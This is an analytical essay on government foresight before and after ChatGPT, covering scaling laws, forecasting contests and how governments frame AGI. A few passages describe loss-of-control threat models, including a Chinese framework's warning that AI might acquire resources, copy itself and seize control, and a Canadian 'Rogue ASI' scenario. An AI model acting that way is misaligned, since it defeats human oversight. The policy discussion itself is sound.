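One good clue had been the growth of OpenAI's image generator, DALL·E 2, which went from 200 testers in March 2022 to more than 1.5 million users in September, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). Anyone following those numbers could have guessed that the public would like a generative tool that needed no technical skill. But a waiting list had controlled the growth, and 1.5 million users is still far fewer than 100 million.

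### The argument that capability was the surprise

The opposite argument starts from how few officials had tried a language model. Bowie (2023) recounts that Britain's ambassador to France, Menna Rawlings, tested ChatGPT in March 2023 because she kept hearing about it. She asked for an amusing speech on relations between the two countries, and it cited the battles of Waterloo and Trafalgar as times they had stood shoulder to shoulder. This is one anecdote, but the questions from British departments suggest that she was not unusual. Such officials were probably less convinced by reading in 2021 that a machine could write a news story than by watching one answer their own question.

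The AI Council, whose members did know the field, also described a change in capability, which they called a "gear-change" in their December memo. In *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), the Council explained that the AI of the previous ten years had been accurate at tightly specified tasks, whereas the new models could answer questions on many subjects. Some of the more sophisticated abilities seemed to appear only in very large models. Even professional forecasters had expected slower progress on AI benchmarks.

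GPT-4 followed in March 2023, almost three years after GPT-3. But officials who had first encountered a language model in December saw two big advances in under four months, and could reasonably have concluded that AI was improving at that speed. Part of their shock came from having started paying attention late. Australian officials still had this impression of speed in mid-2023, when PM&C's *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Large Language Models Departmental Brief* (2023) said that the speed of innovation created uncertainty about the models' "full implications", including for national security.

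A more basic objection to treating the chat page as mere packaging is that understanding what an unskilled person wants is itself an ability. CSET found that GPT-3 worked best with a skilled operator who wrote the prompts and edited the results, whereas ChatGPT could do something useful with a plain request from a twelve-year-old. This ability was also the reason so many people adopted the product. The AI Council listed accessibility separately from capability and said that accessibility explained much of the excitement. The distinction is useful, but extra training had improved both accessibility and capability at once.

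Even so, this argument mainly shows that officials were unfamiliar with the technology, not that they couldn't have known about it. Langan Riekhof and Lin would still count that as a surprise, because their framework depends on whether policymakers were prepared. They point out that warnings fail when they arrive too early or when decision makers are occupied with something more urgent. In 2021 most governments were occupied with Covid-19.

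### Whether an event can be unlikely if nobody assessed it

To count as a wild card, an event must have seemed unlikely beforehand, and it is hard to say whether mass adoption of a chatbot did. No foresight report considered the possibility, which is different from judging it unlikely.

Governments had no guidance ready for schools or civil servants. This could equally mean that they thought they wouldn't need any soon or that they had never considered the question. The difference matters in practice because only in the first case did they make a decision that they could defend or revise, as a ministry does when it gives an event a 2 per cent chance and decides not to prepare.

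A better test is what a well-informed person would have said if asked in October 2022. The answer depends heavily on how precisely the question describes the event. Very few products have reached 100 million users in two months, so a sensible forecaster would have given a very low probability to a language model doing so by the end of January 2023. The same forecaster, knowing about GPT-3 and DALL·E, might well have thought it more likely than not that some such product would have 100 million users by 2027.

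### A verdict on each surprise

| Part of the definition | Capability | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Judged unlikely | No. Specialists had tested most of it and published the results | Not assessed, but an informed forecaster would have thought the speed unlikely |
| Sudden | No. It developed in public over almost four years | Yes. It took about two months |
| Large in effect | Yes, but mostly after people adopted it | Yes, on schools, offices and legislation |

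ChatGPT's capability was therefore not a wild card, even though it astonished many people. It better fits a category from the futurist Oliver Markley, who considers an event's credibility as well as its probability and impact. The foresight blog Hinesight explains that one of his types covers events that experts consider probable but other people do not find credible. Markley calls these wild cards too, which stretches the term, because governments could then turn a wild card into an ordinary risk by talking to the right experts. In this case, those experts were giving interviews to the trade press.

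The speed of ChatGPT's adoption counts as a wild card if "judged unlikely" means that an informed person would have judged it unlikely beforehand. It would be unfair to criticise a government for failing to predict 100 million visitors by January 2023, when OpenAI itself did not have enough servers to meet demand.

But governments could have prepared without predicting the month of ChatGPT's release. Once CSET had shown in 2021 that a machine could write convincing prose, an education department could have asked what would happen to homework when pupils could use one. A few pages of advice, written then and kept until needed, would have been as useful in 2025 as in 2022.

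## Why foresight before 2022 gave little weight to scaling language models

To prepare for machine-written homework in 2021, an education department would first have needed a reason to think that language models would keep improving. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", which OpenAI researchers published in January 2020, provided one by giving a simple formula for how much a language model improves as its developers use more computing power. None of the main foresight reports that governments published before ChatGPT discussed the paper. There are several possible explanations, and some reflect worse on governments than others.

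### The formula

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters, and measured the loss of each. Loss is a score for how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a piece of text. If the developer picks a suitable model size and has enough data, loss depends on the computing power used in training, C:

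loss = (constant ÷ C)^0.05

Using ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about 11 per cent (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). Using a hundred times as much cuts it by 21 per cent, and a thousand times as much by 29 per cent.

An official might have underestimated what an 11 per cent cut in loss from ten times the computing power meant, because loss is a logarithmic measure. A loss of 3 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 5 per cent, and cutting that loss by 11 per cent raises the probability to about 7 per cent. Loss also has a floor, because nobody can perfectly predict what a person will write next. Kaplan and colleagues guessed, very roughly, that the floor was near 1.7. If so, an 11 per cent cut from 2.5 would remove about a third of the gap between the loss and its floor.

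The more important finding for forecasters was that the network's exact shape hardly mattered. Making a model deeper or wider while keeping its total size the same changed the loss by only a few per cent. A company could therefore make progress by buying more chips and data, without waiting for a new invention. Some of the trends held over more than a ten-million-fold range.

Kaplan and colleagues also cautioned that they had no solid theory of why the pattern held and that it must eventually level off. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise stresses diminishing returns, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a fit to a limited range, not a universal theorem.

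### Why lower loss did not reveal new abilities

The formula could predict a language model's loss score, but not whether the model could write an essay or find a weakness in a bank's code, which is what a minister would need to know. Kaplan and colleagues made this point themselves, noting that steady growth in an economy does not show which technologies are producing it.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, February 2022), written partly for policymakers, explained that tests of small language models could fail to reveal what larger ones would be able to do. The clearest example is three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of the sums right, a model with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the full model with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Someone who had tested only the small models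 would have concluded that language models could not add. Scores on exam questions showed a similar jump. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30 per cent, when guessing would give 25, but the version with 280 billion scored 60.

Any one task is a tiny part of everything a language model predicts, so performance on it can jump even while the overall loss falls smoothly with scale. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to daily weather, which varies much more than seasonal averages do. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) describes a company that trains a larger model as "buying a mystery box". The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) still found it unclear whether anyone could reliably predict specific abilities far in advance.

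An official who understood the research on scaling in 2021 could have told a minister that language models would probably improve at many tasks, but that nobody knew which tasks or when. That briefing would have been vague, but it would have been enough to write a foresight scenario.

### How fast computing power was growing

The formula is of little use for forecasting unless one also knows how quickly developers are adding computing power. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated this rate from 123 milestone AI systems. The computing power used to train such systems doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. From late 2015 a few companies trained much larger systems, whose training computing power started far higher and doubled about every ten months.

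Combining those rates with the formula gives these results for a decade:

| Doubling time | Growth in ten years | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months (before 2010) | 64-fold | 19% |
| 10 months (largest systems from late 2015) | About 4,000-fold | 34% |
| 6 months (most systems since 2010) | About a million-fold | 50% |

Foresight teams tracked computing power by the speed of machines. The British defence ministry's supercomputer figures from 2018 imply that this speed doubled about every 15 months. The computing power used to train AI systems grew faster because companies were also spending more on each system, which a team that watched only the hardware would have missed.

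### Late evidence and paper counts

Production lag plausibly explains why the oldest reports gave little weight to scaling. The British edition of 2018 and the technology notes behind NATO's 2020 edition both predate the scaling-law paper. But teams with fresher evidence did no better, which suggests that lag was not the main cause. The American and European reports of 2021 both used evidence from months after OpenAI described GPT-3. The British edition of 2024, with a lag of about eleven months, still began its AI section with small devices.

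The growth in computing power was also public before the formula was. According to Sevilla and colleagues, Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI reported in May 2018 that training computation was doubling every 3.4 months. The estimated rate later proved too fast, but it was available five months before the British edition.

Another possible reason is the habit of finding important subjects by counting publications. NATO's software did this with keywords, and the British team of 2018 began partly with the subjects that had the most publications. This method gives little weight to a development that depends on a few very expensive systems. Even among the milestone systems that Sevilla and colleagues collected for 2016 to 2022, only 19 of 79 were in the large-scale group, and the share in the ordinary research literature must have been far smaller.

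Reliance on counting only partly explains why foresight teams missed language models, because teams that relied more on reading and discussion missed them too. The National Intelligence Council held dozens of workshops, and Gaub wrote her 2019 edition alone. A better count would have helped NATO in particular. For example, ranking AI systems by the computing power used to train them would have put the large models at the top.

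### Categories and specialists

Foresight teams gave little weight to scaling language models because nearly all of them sorted AI by use. The British survey of 2018 put all of AI in one category, and other teams wrote about "AI and automation" as a single trend, which let them discuss robots and believe they had covered the subject. Finland and Japan used long lists of narrow topics, but these did not solve the problem either. A list of any length could have grouped translation, programming and essay-writing under a heading such as "systems that improve when developers enlarge them".

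The National Intelligence Council thanked 17 regional experts for outlooks covering the next five and twenty years, but mentioned no similar panel for technology. This might explain why its report gave little weight to scaling, though it is unclear whether consulting 17 specialists in language software instead would have changed that.

Consulting language researchers would probably not have led foresight teams to give scaling more weight. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP) in May and June 2022, six months before ChatGPT, and analysed 327 responses. Only 17 per cent agreed that scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in their field. Half thought that explicit representations of grammar and meaning would be necessary for some problems. Thirty per cent expected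 an "NLP winter" within ten years, with funding and jobs falling by at least half.

The 17 per cent figure needs careful interpretation because the statement was extreme. A person could reject it and still expect large models to transform office work. In the same survey, 57 per cent saw recent large models as significant steps towards AGI, and 73 per cent thought it plausible that AI would change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The survey also covered only about 5 per cent of active researchers, and 73 per cent of respondents worked in universities. Still, a government that had invited a dozen respondents at random would have heard considerable doubt about scaling.

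The people most confident in scaling worked at a few companies. Kaplan's team was mostly at OpenAI, and Ganguli's was at Anthropic. Officials had good reason to be wary of firms with a commercial interest in AI, but a foresight team that did not consult those firms had little chance to hear and question their case for scaling.

### Consensus and the fear of science fiction

Forecasting procedures that seek agreement can remove the most useful opinion. In Japan's surveys, some predicted dates moved later after respondents saw the group's answers, which shows how this could happen. Averages and medians can also hide such an opinion. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes an expert panel that estimated the chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The most optimistic quarter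 of the panel said 81 per cent and the least optimistic quarter said 30. Less than a year after Wladawsky-Berger wrote, AI had solved or helped to solve at least one of the problems. A minister who saw only the median would not have known that many of the experts thought such a result likely.

But seeking consensus can only remove an unusual view from a report if a participant holds that view. The published accounts don't suggest that any foresight team heard a case for scaling and then cut it. Gaub had no co-author to satisfy, and she wrote about superintelligence without mentioning language models. Consensus would be a much stronger explanation if drafts or workshop notes showed that someone raised GPT-3 and lost the argument.

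Fear of seeming to write science fiction is the explanation that fits the evidence worst. Government reports included the singularity, rogue AI, captured asteroids and life in virtual reality, all of which a team afraid of ridicule would have avoided. The case for scaling was much duller: a program for predicting text would get better if its developers made it bigger. Many people's attitude to language models was closer to indifference. According to *Empiricists vs extrapolators*, published by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, dismissing them was still normal around the time of ChatGPT's release.

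Embarrassment may have had more effect on how forecasters treated AGI. NATO's forecasters called AGI perhaps "chimeric", and forecasters who think a goal is imaginary have little reason to ask which current systems might lead to it. But embarrassment is only a guess at their motive, and they may simply have believed what they wrote.

### Forecasters who gave numbers

The last possible explanation is that governments refused to give probabilities. If this kept them from foreseeing the effects of scaling, people who did give probabilities should have foreseen those effects.

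In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, opened a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four tests for June 2022 and the three years after that. The tests included MATH, which consists of competition problems with written answers, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams from secondary school to postgraduate level. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported the first results.

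| Test | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 68% |

Both results were far outside what the forecasters thought likely. The MATH score had been 6.9 per cent when the contest began, and the forecasters had not expected it to pass 50 per cent until 2025. AI also did somewhat better than forecast at recognising actions in video, but somewhat worse at resisting images designed to fool it.

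The record MATH result came out on the day of the deadline, and the forecasters would have looked much more accurate if it had appeared a day later. The contest website also limited how wide a range they could give on some questions. But Steinhardt had separately paid a respected forecasting group to predict the 2026 MATH score without that limit, and the score reached in June 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

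He thought the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse, though he had no recorded predictions to prove it. He himself had thought the forecasters were too optimistic about MATH. When his group released the test, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond AI.

A year later, forecasters who recorded numerical predictions had become more accurate. Steinhardt (2023) found in *AI forecasting two years in* that his own new predictions for both tests were about right, and that the public forecasting site Metaculus had done slightly better. In a separate tournament, AI experts looked more accurate than superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting other kinds of events). The superforecasters had at first given about a 5 per cent chance that the MATH score would exceed 55 per cent in 2024, but it reached 69.6 per cent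 by June 2023. Steinhardt attributed the gains on MMLU mainly to scaling.

### What AI researchers expected

Surveys of AI researchers show how little attention most of them paid to scaling before ChatGPT. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50 per cent chance of machines outperforming people at every task by about 2061. In a similar survey in 2022, the date was 2060, only one year earlier, although the transformer, GPT-2, GPT-3 and the scaling-law paper had all appeared since the first survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the date from the 2016 survey slipped from 2062 to 2076 when researchers were surveyed again in 2019.

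*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Their combined forecast was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. The researchers could have read about scaling in 2020, but most seem to have changed their minds only after using the products or seeing them used, much like the officials who asked for urgent briefings.

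The dates depend heavily on how the question is asked. When Grace and colleagues asked when all occupations, rather than all tasks, could be automated, researchers answered 2116, although the two questions describe nearly the same thing. Researchers asked to name a year for a 50 per cent chance gave dates half as far away as those asked for probabilities for fixed years. The dates for the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys moved earlier by an average of only one year. The 13-year shift is good evidence that opinion changed, but the 2047 date is too unreliable to plan around.

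In 2023 the researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it took about three.

### Forecasts since ChatGPT

Language models were widely known by 2025, so recent forecasts show whether forecasters had learned to expect fast progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that when those leaders said something would happen in six months, it took six to eighteen months.

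Todd's own forecasts were also wrong. He predicted that AI would score 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026. That was well above the forecasters' average, but AI reached 53 per cent a year before then. He blames part of his error on misreading the scale. When scores double steadily, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20, but he treated it more like one from 10 to 12. The British defence ministry had made a similar mistake with its funding and computing trends.

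Some forecasts of AI progress were accurate, so it is a little too strong to say that almost everyone was too slow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, against an actual 40.7. The median was also close on several other tests, though it was 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. However, forecasts for a single year are easier, and the people who answer such surveys probably follow AI closely. Todd also points out that he and most other forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

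### Which failures belonged to governments

Like governments, paid forecasters, AI researchers and superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would advance, and many did so again after ChatGPT. A foresight team that had given probabilities in 2020 would probably have set them too low.

Steinhardt's forecasters underestimated progress, but their forecasts were still far more useful than the foresight reports. In 2021 they expected a single kind of system to answer more than half the questions in a wide range of exams within a year, and to solve more than half of a set of competition problems by 2025. A ministry that believed these forecasts would have started to think about the effects on exams, homework and office work. Government reports of the same period discussed driverless cars and factory robots but made no forecasts about language models.

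Governments also gave themselves few chances to correct their mistakes. Forecasts in Steinhardt's contest clearly failed one year and improved the next. A team that publishes every four or five years, without numerical forecasts, does not get that kind of feedback. Japan does check its dated forecasts, but on a similar cycle. The refusal to give probabilities did little to cause the original oversight, but it helps explain why the British and NATO reports changed so little after GPT-3.

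### The bet on scaling, and the case for doubting it

Some people did act on scaling laws before ChatGPT. In February 2022, Ganguli and colleagues listed about a dozen large models, including GPT-3, Gopher, and several from China and South Korea. They argued that scaling laws made such investments less risky, since a developer could calculate roughly how much better a model would be before paying to train it. Outside the laboratories, Daniel Kokotajlo published a long forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021, and later assessed it in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Todd counts his later scenario, *AI 2027*, among the most accurate, because events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as it described.

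These people are easy to pick out now, but in 2020 and 2021 they were competing for attention with believers in the Metaverse, which also had heavy corporate funding. Connected devices had also spread more slowly than European forecasters expected. Even people who follow AI for a living are often wrong about the next twelve months. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts made between 2018 and 2025, and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong.

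Careful analysts also had specific reasons to think that scaling would stall. Sevilla and colleagues cite one analysis which found that GPT-3 had used only one and a half times as much computing power as the largest system of 2017, and others which argued that the cost was becoming unmanageable. In 2022 Lohn and Musser concluded that the growth in computing power was unsustainable and that a slowdown might already have begun. Lohn was the CSET researcher who had warned journalists about GPT-3's ability to write propaganda, so even someone who took language models very seriously could doubt that they would keep growing.

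Kaplan and colleagues also warned in their scaling-law paper that their formulas would contradict one another at about 10,000 petaflop-days of computing, or roughly 9 × 10²³ calculations, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. By early 2022, the trend in training computation for the largest systems had reached about 8 × 10²³ calculations. A cautious reader could have concluded that the formulas were about to fail, shortly before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released.

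These are strong reasons not to blame a government for failing to predict that scaling would continue, but weaker reasons for leaving the possibility out of its reports. Unlike the Metaverse, scaling had been measured over a huge range, and anyone could check each year whether the next model still followed the same pattern. Foresight teams can also write about developments they do not consider likely. *Global Trends 2040* gave a scenario to a food catastrophe without claiming that one was probable. It could have given another to a further thousandfold rise in the computing power used to train language models, which would have happened by around 2029 if the ten-month trend had continued.

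## How governments differ in framing AGI and superintelligence

Governments that expected AI to keep improving still had to decide what kind of problem AGI would be. Their public documents treat it in five main ways, and each leads to different preparations:

- If AGI is a race to win, the main danger is that a rival gets there first, and a government needs money, chips and electricity.
- If it could mean a loss of control, a government needs safety research, limits on development and agreements with its rivals.
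- If it is a matter for regulation and rights, lawmakers decide what companies may build and sell, and what people can do when AI harms them.
- If it is an economic and social transition, ministries plan for retraining, taxes and the people who lose their jobs.
- If it is speculation to set aside, nobody has to do anything yet.

Many documents mix two or three of these, and one country can use several at once.

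### The United States since 2016

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a White House report from October 2016, advised that long-term worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. The White House's technology committee shared what it took to be the view of private-sector experts, that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades" (reprinted in Robotics Law Journal, 2016). The report's conclusion calls general AI very unlikely within 20 years (quoted in Civic Tech Field Guide, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*).

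The White House report did recommend research on AI's longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, welcomed this in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). But in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) objected that the White House had compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing. He suspected that it had chosen a mild comparison to avoid alarming the public.

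Seven years later President Biden presented AI mainly as a matter for regulation and rights. His October 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, begins with AI's potential for promise and peril and the benefits of responsible use. It then lists the dangers of irresponsible use, starting with fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, followed by harm to workers and competition, and ending with risks to national security.

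The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the clearest American call for a race while Biden was still in office. The first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted Congress to fund AI, cloud and data-centre companies through multiyear contracts. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its "DX" rating, which puts a project's orders ahead of other customers', but neither measure addresses how to keep AGI under control.

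The commission's definition of AGI also combines two goals. It describes systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, then adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A machine could match an ordinary professional at everything and still fall well short of the best mathematician. Officials running the programme could not tell from this definition whether their goal was AGI or superintelligence.

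President Trump made the AI race official policy. His January 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025) commits the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), an order on science signed that November, describes the country as "in a race". Democrats largely shared this goal. Axios (2025) reported broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, and members of both supported keeping America's lead at a June 2026 hearing, according to *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026).

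The law that requires the Pentagon to plan for AGI is less one-sided. The U.S. Congress, in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), told the defence secretary to set up a committee by April 2026, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its work covers:

- a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve" AGI
- forecasts of the technologies that might lead there
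- what rivals are doing, including any attempt to build AGI themselves
- ways for people to override AI, and the effects on commanders

The U.S. law establishing the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee combines the race framing with concern about control, and it calls for the forecasts that most foresight teams left out. It defines "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. The original bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), would have called the group the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee.

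### When all AI is "Super Intelligence"

*Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order that Trump signed on 29 September, requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their reports, websites and letters. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's definition of the new term, which is the definition of AI in existing law and covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. The term therefore includes email spam filters, which the National Intelligence Council used as its example of narrow AI in 2021.

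*AI by any other name?* (Dickey) says that Trump's order does not change the legal definition of AI for now. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition. Use of the new term is uneven. The State Department calls one of its projects a flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then uses "AI" four times on the same page. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "AI". Representative Ted Lieu wants Congress to reserve "super intelligence" for models that are close to superintelligence or have reached it.

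This matters for foresight because American officials now have no approved word for AI that far exceeds human abilities. A search of federal documents for "super intelligence" will return passages about chatbots, school competitions and tax software, so anyone comparing these documents with foreign ones has to look at what each passage describes. Trump himself drew a distinction in December, when he said the technology might sometimes be "too super" and people had to be a little careful with it.

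### China, Singapore and France

China's State Council published the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in July 2017. The plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan. This made AI a race of sorts, but the goal was industrial growth across many uses of AI, and the plan did not depend on building a single system that would decide the race.

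A Chinese standards committee's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, published in September 2024, was more specific about loss of control than the British defence ministry's report of the same month. Most of the framework covers familiar subjects such as bias, privacy and fake content, but it also warns that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. The committee published a second version a year later.

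American officials often assume that China is racing them to AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that a shortage of resources and Beijing's own priorities have led Chinese developers to compete in other ways. The usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, adds to the confusion because it can also mean general-purpose AI. A reader in Washington may see a plan for a machine that outperforms everybody when an official in Beijing is calling for more systems like GPT-4.

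Singapore has presented the control of advanced AI as a shared research problem. In 2025 it hosted a conference that brought together researchers from American and Chinese institutions and produced the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Participants agreed on research topics in three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them after release. As a research agenda rather than a forecast, the document gives no date for AGI. Singapore is a small state that trades with both the United States and China, so it has good reason to choose a subject they can cooperate on.

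France's government-appointed AI commission framed AI in economic terms in March 2024. It expected neither mass unemployment nor an automatic rise in growth, and asked for about €5 billion a year for five years, mainly so that France would not depend on foreign technology. Its forecast was close to what had happened by 2026, but it gave ministers little reason to consider what they would do if AI became much more capable.

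### Europe and a "mere regulatory challenge"

The European Union has mostly treated advanced AI as something to regulate, but its leaders have started to say that AGI may be near. In 2025 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen recalled that officials had once thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said. The Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* also anticipated that the next generation of models might be a leap towards AGI.

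Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) quote both statements in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a study for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, and argue that Europe cannot treat AGI as a "mere regulatory challenge". They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. This definition is less demanding than the American commission's, since it leaves out tasks that nobody pays for and doesn't require beating the best people. They think AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier.

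The study concludes that Europe is underprepared. Europe hosts about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and its companies' models are 6 to 12 months behind the leading ones. Few people in government there follow the most advanced models closely. The study warns that Europe may have to choose between depending on foreign AI and losing economic and strategic weight. It proposes that von der Leyen commission a report on AGI preparedness, modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness.

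Negele and colleagues drew on about 300 sources, but the core of their review covers only English-language work. They could easily have missed planning by national ministries that publish in French, German or Polish, so their criticism of EU institutions is probably better founded than their criticism of member states.

### A Canadian workshop on rogue superintelligence

On 26 March 2025 the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. CIGI published the results in 2026.

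The organisers built their scenarios from three uncertainties: how fast AI's capabilities grow, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the front. They combined these into five situations for 2030:

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Much as it was, but easier to control | Misuse |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced but short of AGI | People gradually hand over decisions |
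| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | A very fast war |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | At least one superintelligence that nobody controls | The end of humanity |

Hyperpower is very close to the outcome the American commission wanted. An adviser to Congress would call it a success if the United States won the AI race and kept control of its system. In Ottawa, Hyperpower was listed as a threat because Canada would have no say over the winner. Two close allies can therefore agree about what AI might become and still disagree about whether that would be good.

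CIGI recommends almost the opposite of a Manhattan Project. Its proposals include preventing anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable, and establishing arms-control agreements between the leading powers. CIGI also warns that the time left could be as little as one or two years. Participants commented on a draft, but the text does not commit them or the Canadian government.

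### The framings side by side

Canada also contributes to the *International AI Safety Report*, the closest thing to a common view among governments. Negele and colleagues note that 30 national governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated experts for the 2025 edition. The 2026 edition, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and published in February, covers "general-purpose AI", so it does not need a definition of AGI. It classes loss of control as a malfunction, alongside unreliable answers, and covers jobs and human autonomy separately. An official can use it without fully accepting any of the five framings.

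The table gives the main framing in each document, which involves some judgement.

| Government or body | Main framing | Quotation or document |
|---|---|---|
| White House, 2016 | Speculation | "at least decades" |
| White House, 2023 | Regulation and rights | Order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI |
| White House, 2025 | Race | "global AI dominance" |
| National Intelligence Council, 2021 | Speculation | "AGI emergence and capability are unclear" |
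| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2024 | Race | "racing to and acquiring" AGI |
| U.S. Congress, 2025 | Race, with some concern about control | Section 1535 of the defence law |
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2024 | Speculation, by omission | *Global Strategic Trends* |
| UK Government Office for Science, 2026 | Economic transition and loss of control | The "Take-Off" scenario |
| NATO, 2025 | Mostly set aside, within a race for AI in general | "even more revolutionary" |
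| OECD foresight staff, 2021 | Loss of control | Humanity "could lose control of its future trajectory" |
| OECD, 2024 | Speculation | "a controversial concept" |
| EU trends report, 2024 | Economic and social transition | "the biggest disruptor since the EU was founded" |
| European Commission | Regulation and rights | AI Act |
| China's State Council, 2017 | Economic growth and race | AI development plan |
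| Chinese standards committee, 2024 | Regulation, with a warning about control | *AI Safety Governance Framework* |
| Singapore, 2025 | Control, as a research problem | *Singapore Consensus* |
| France, 2024 | Economic transition | AI commission's report |
| Privy Council Office and CIGI, 2025 | Loss of control | "Rogue ASI" |
| Policy Horizons Canada, 2026 | Regulation and social change | Four scenarios without AGI |
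| Japan's Delphi survey | None. Experts judge separate topics | "Will not happen" is a possible answer |
| Finland's parliament, 2016 | None. One entry in a technology list | "Artificial general intelligence" |

### Why the framings differ

Having the leading AI companies makes a race look winnable, but this explanation fits the United States better than Britain or China. Google DeepMind is based in London, and one of its founders advised on scenarios in which AI escapes control. The companies also don't all want a race. According to Baird's *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026), the heads of the main American developers were asking for a slowdown and regulation by October 2026, while Congress and the president were far from agreeing on the government's role.

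Rivalry with China explains the American language better, especially because both parties use that language. But the rivalry was already intense when Biden signed an order about fraud and discrimination. The change of president changed the White House's framing more than anything China did in those 15 months. The congressional commission's framing is also weak evidence of how Washington as a whole sees AGI. The commission's legal task is to report on the security effects of economic relations with China, so it would probably describe any important technology as a contest. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's attempt to control AI's whole supply chain, from chips to finished models.

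Consensus rules do little to explain why some government reports discuss AGI more cautiously than others. All 12 members of the commission, from both parties, approved the report that called for a Manhattan Project for AGI. Requiring consensus leads to cautious wording only when members want different things, as OECD member states often do.

Publication date mostly affects whether a government takes AGI seriously. The White House in 2016 and NATO in 2020 thought AGI was unlikely within twenty years, and few official documents since ChatGPT have been as confident of that. But the OECD's foresight staff wrote about losing control of AI as early as 2021, and Policy Horizons Canada still left AGI out of its scenarios in 2026.

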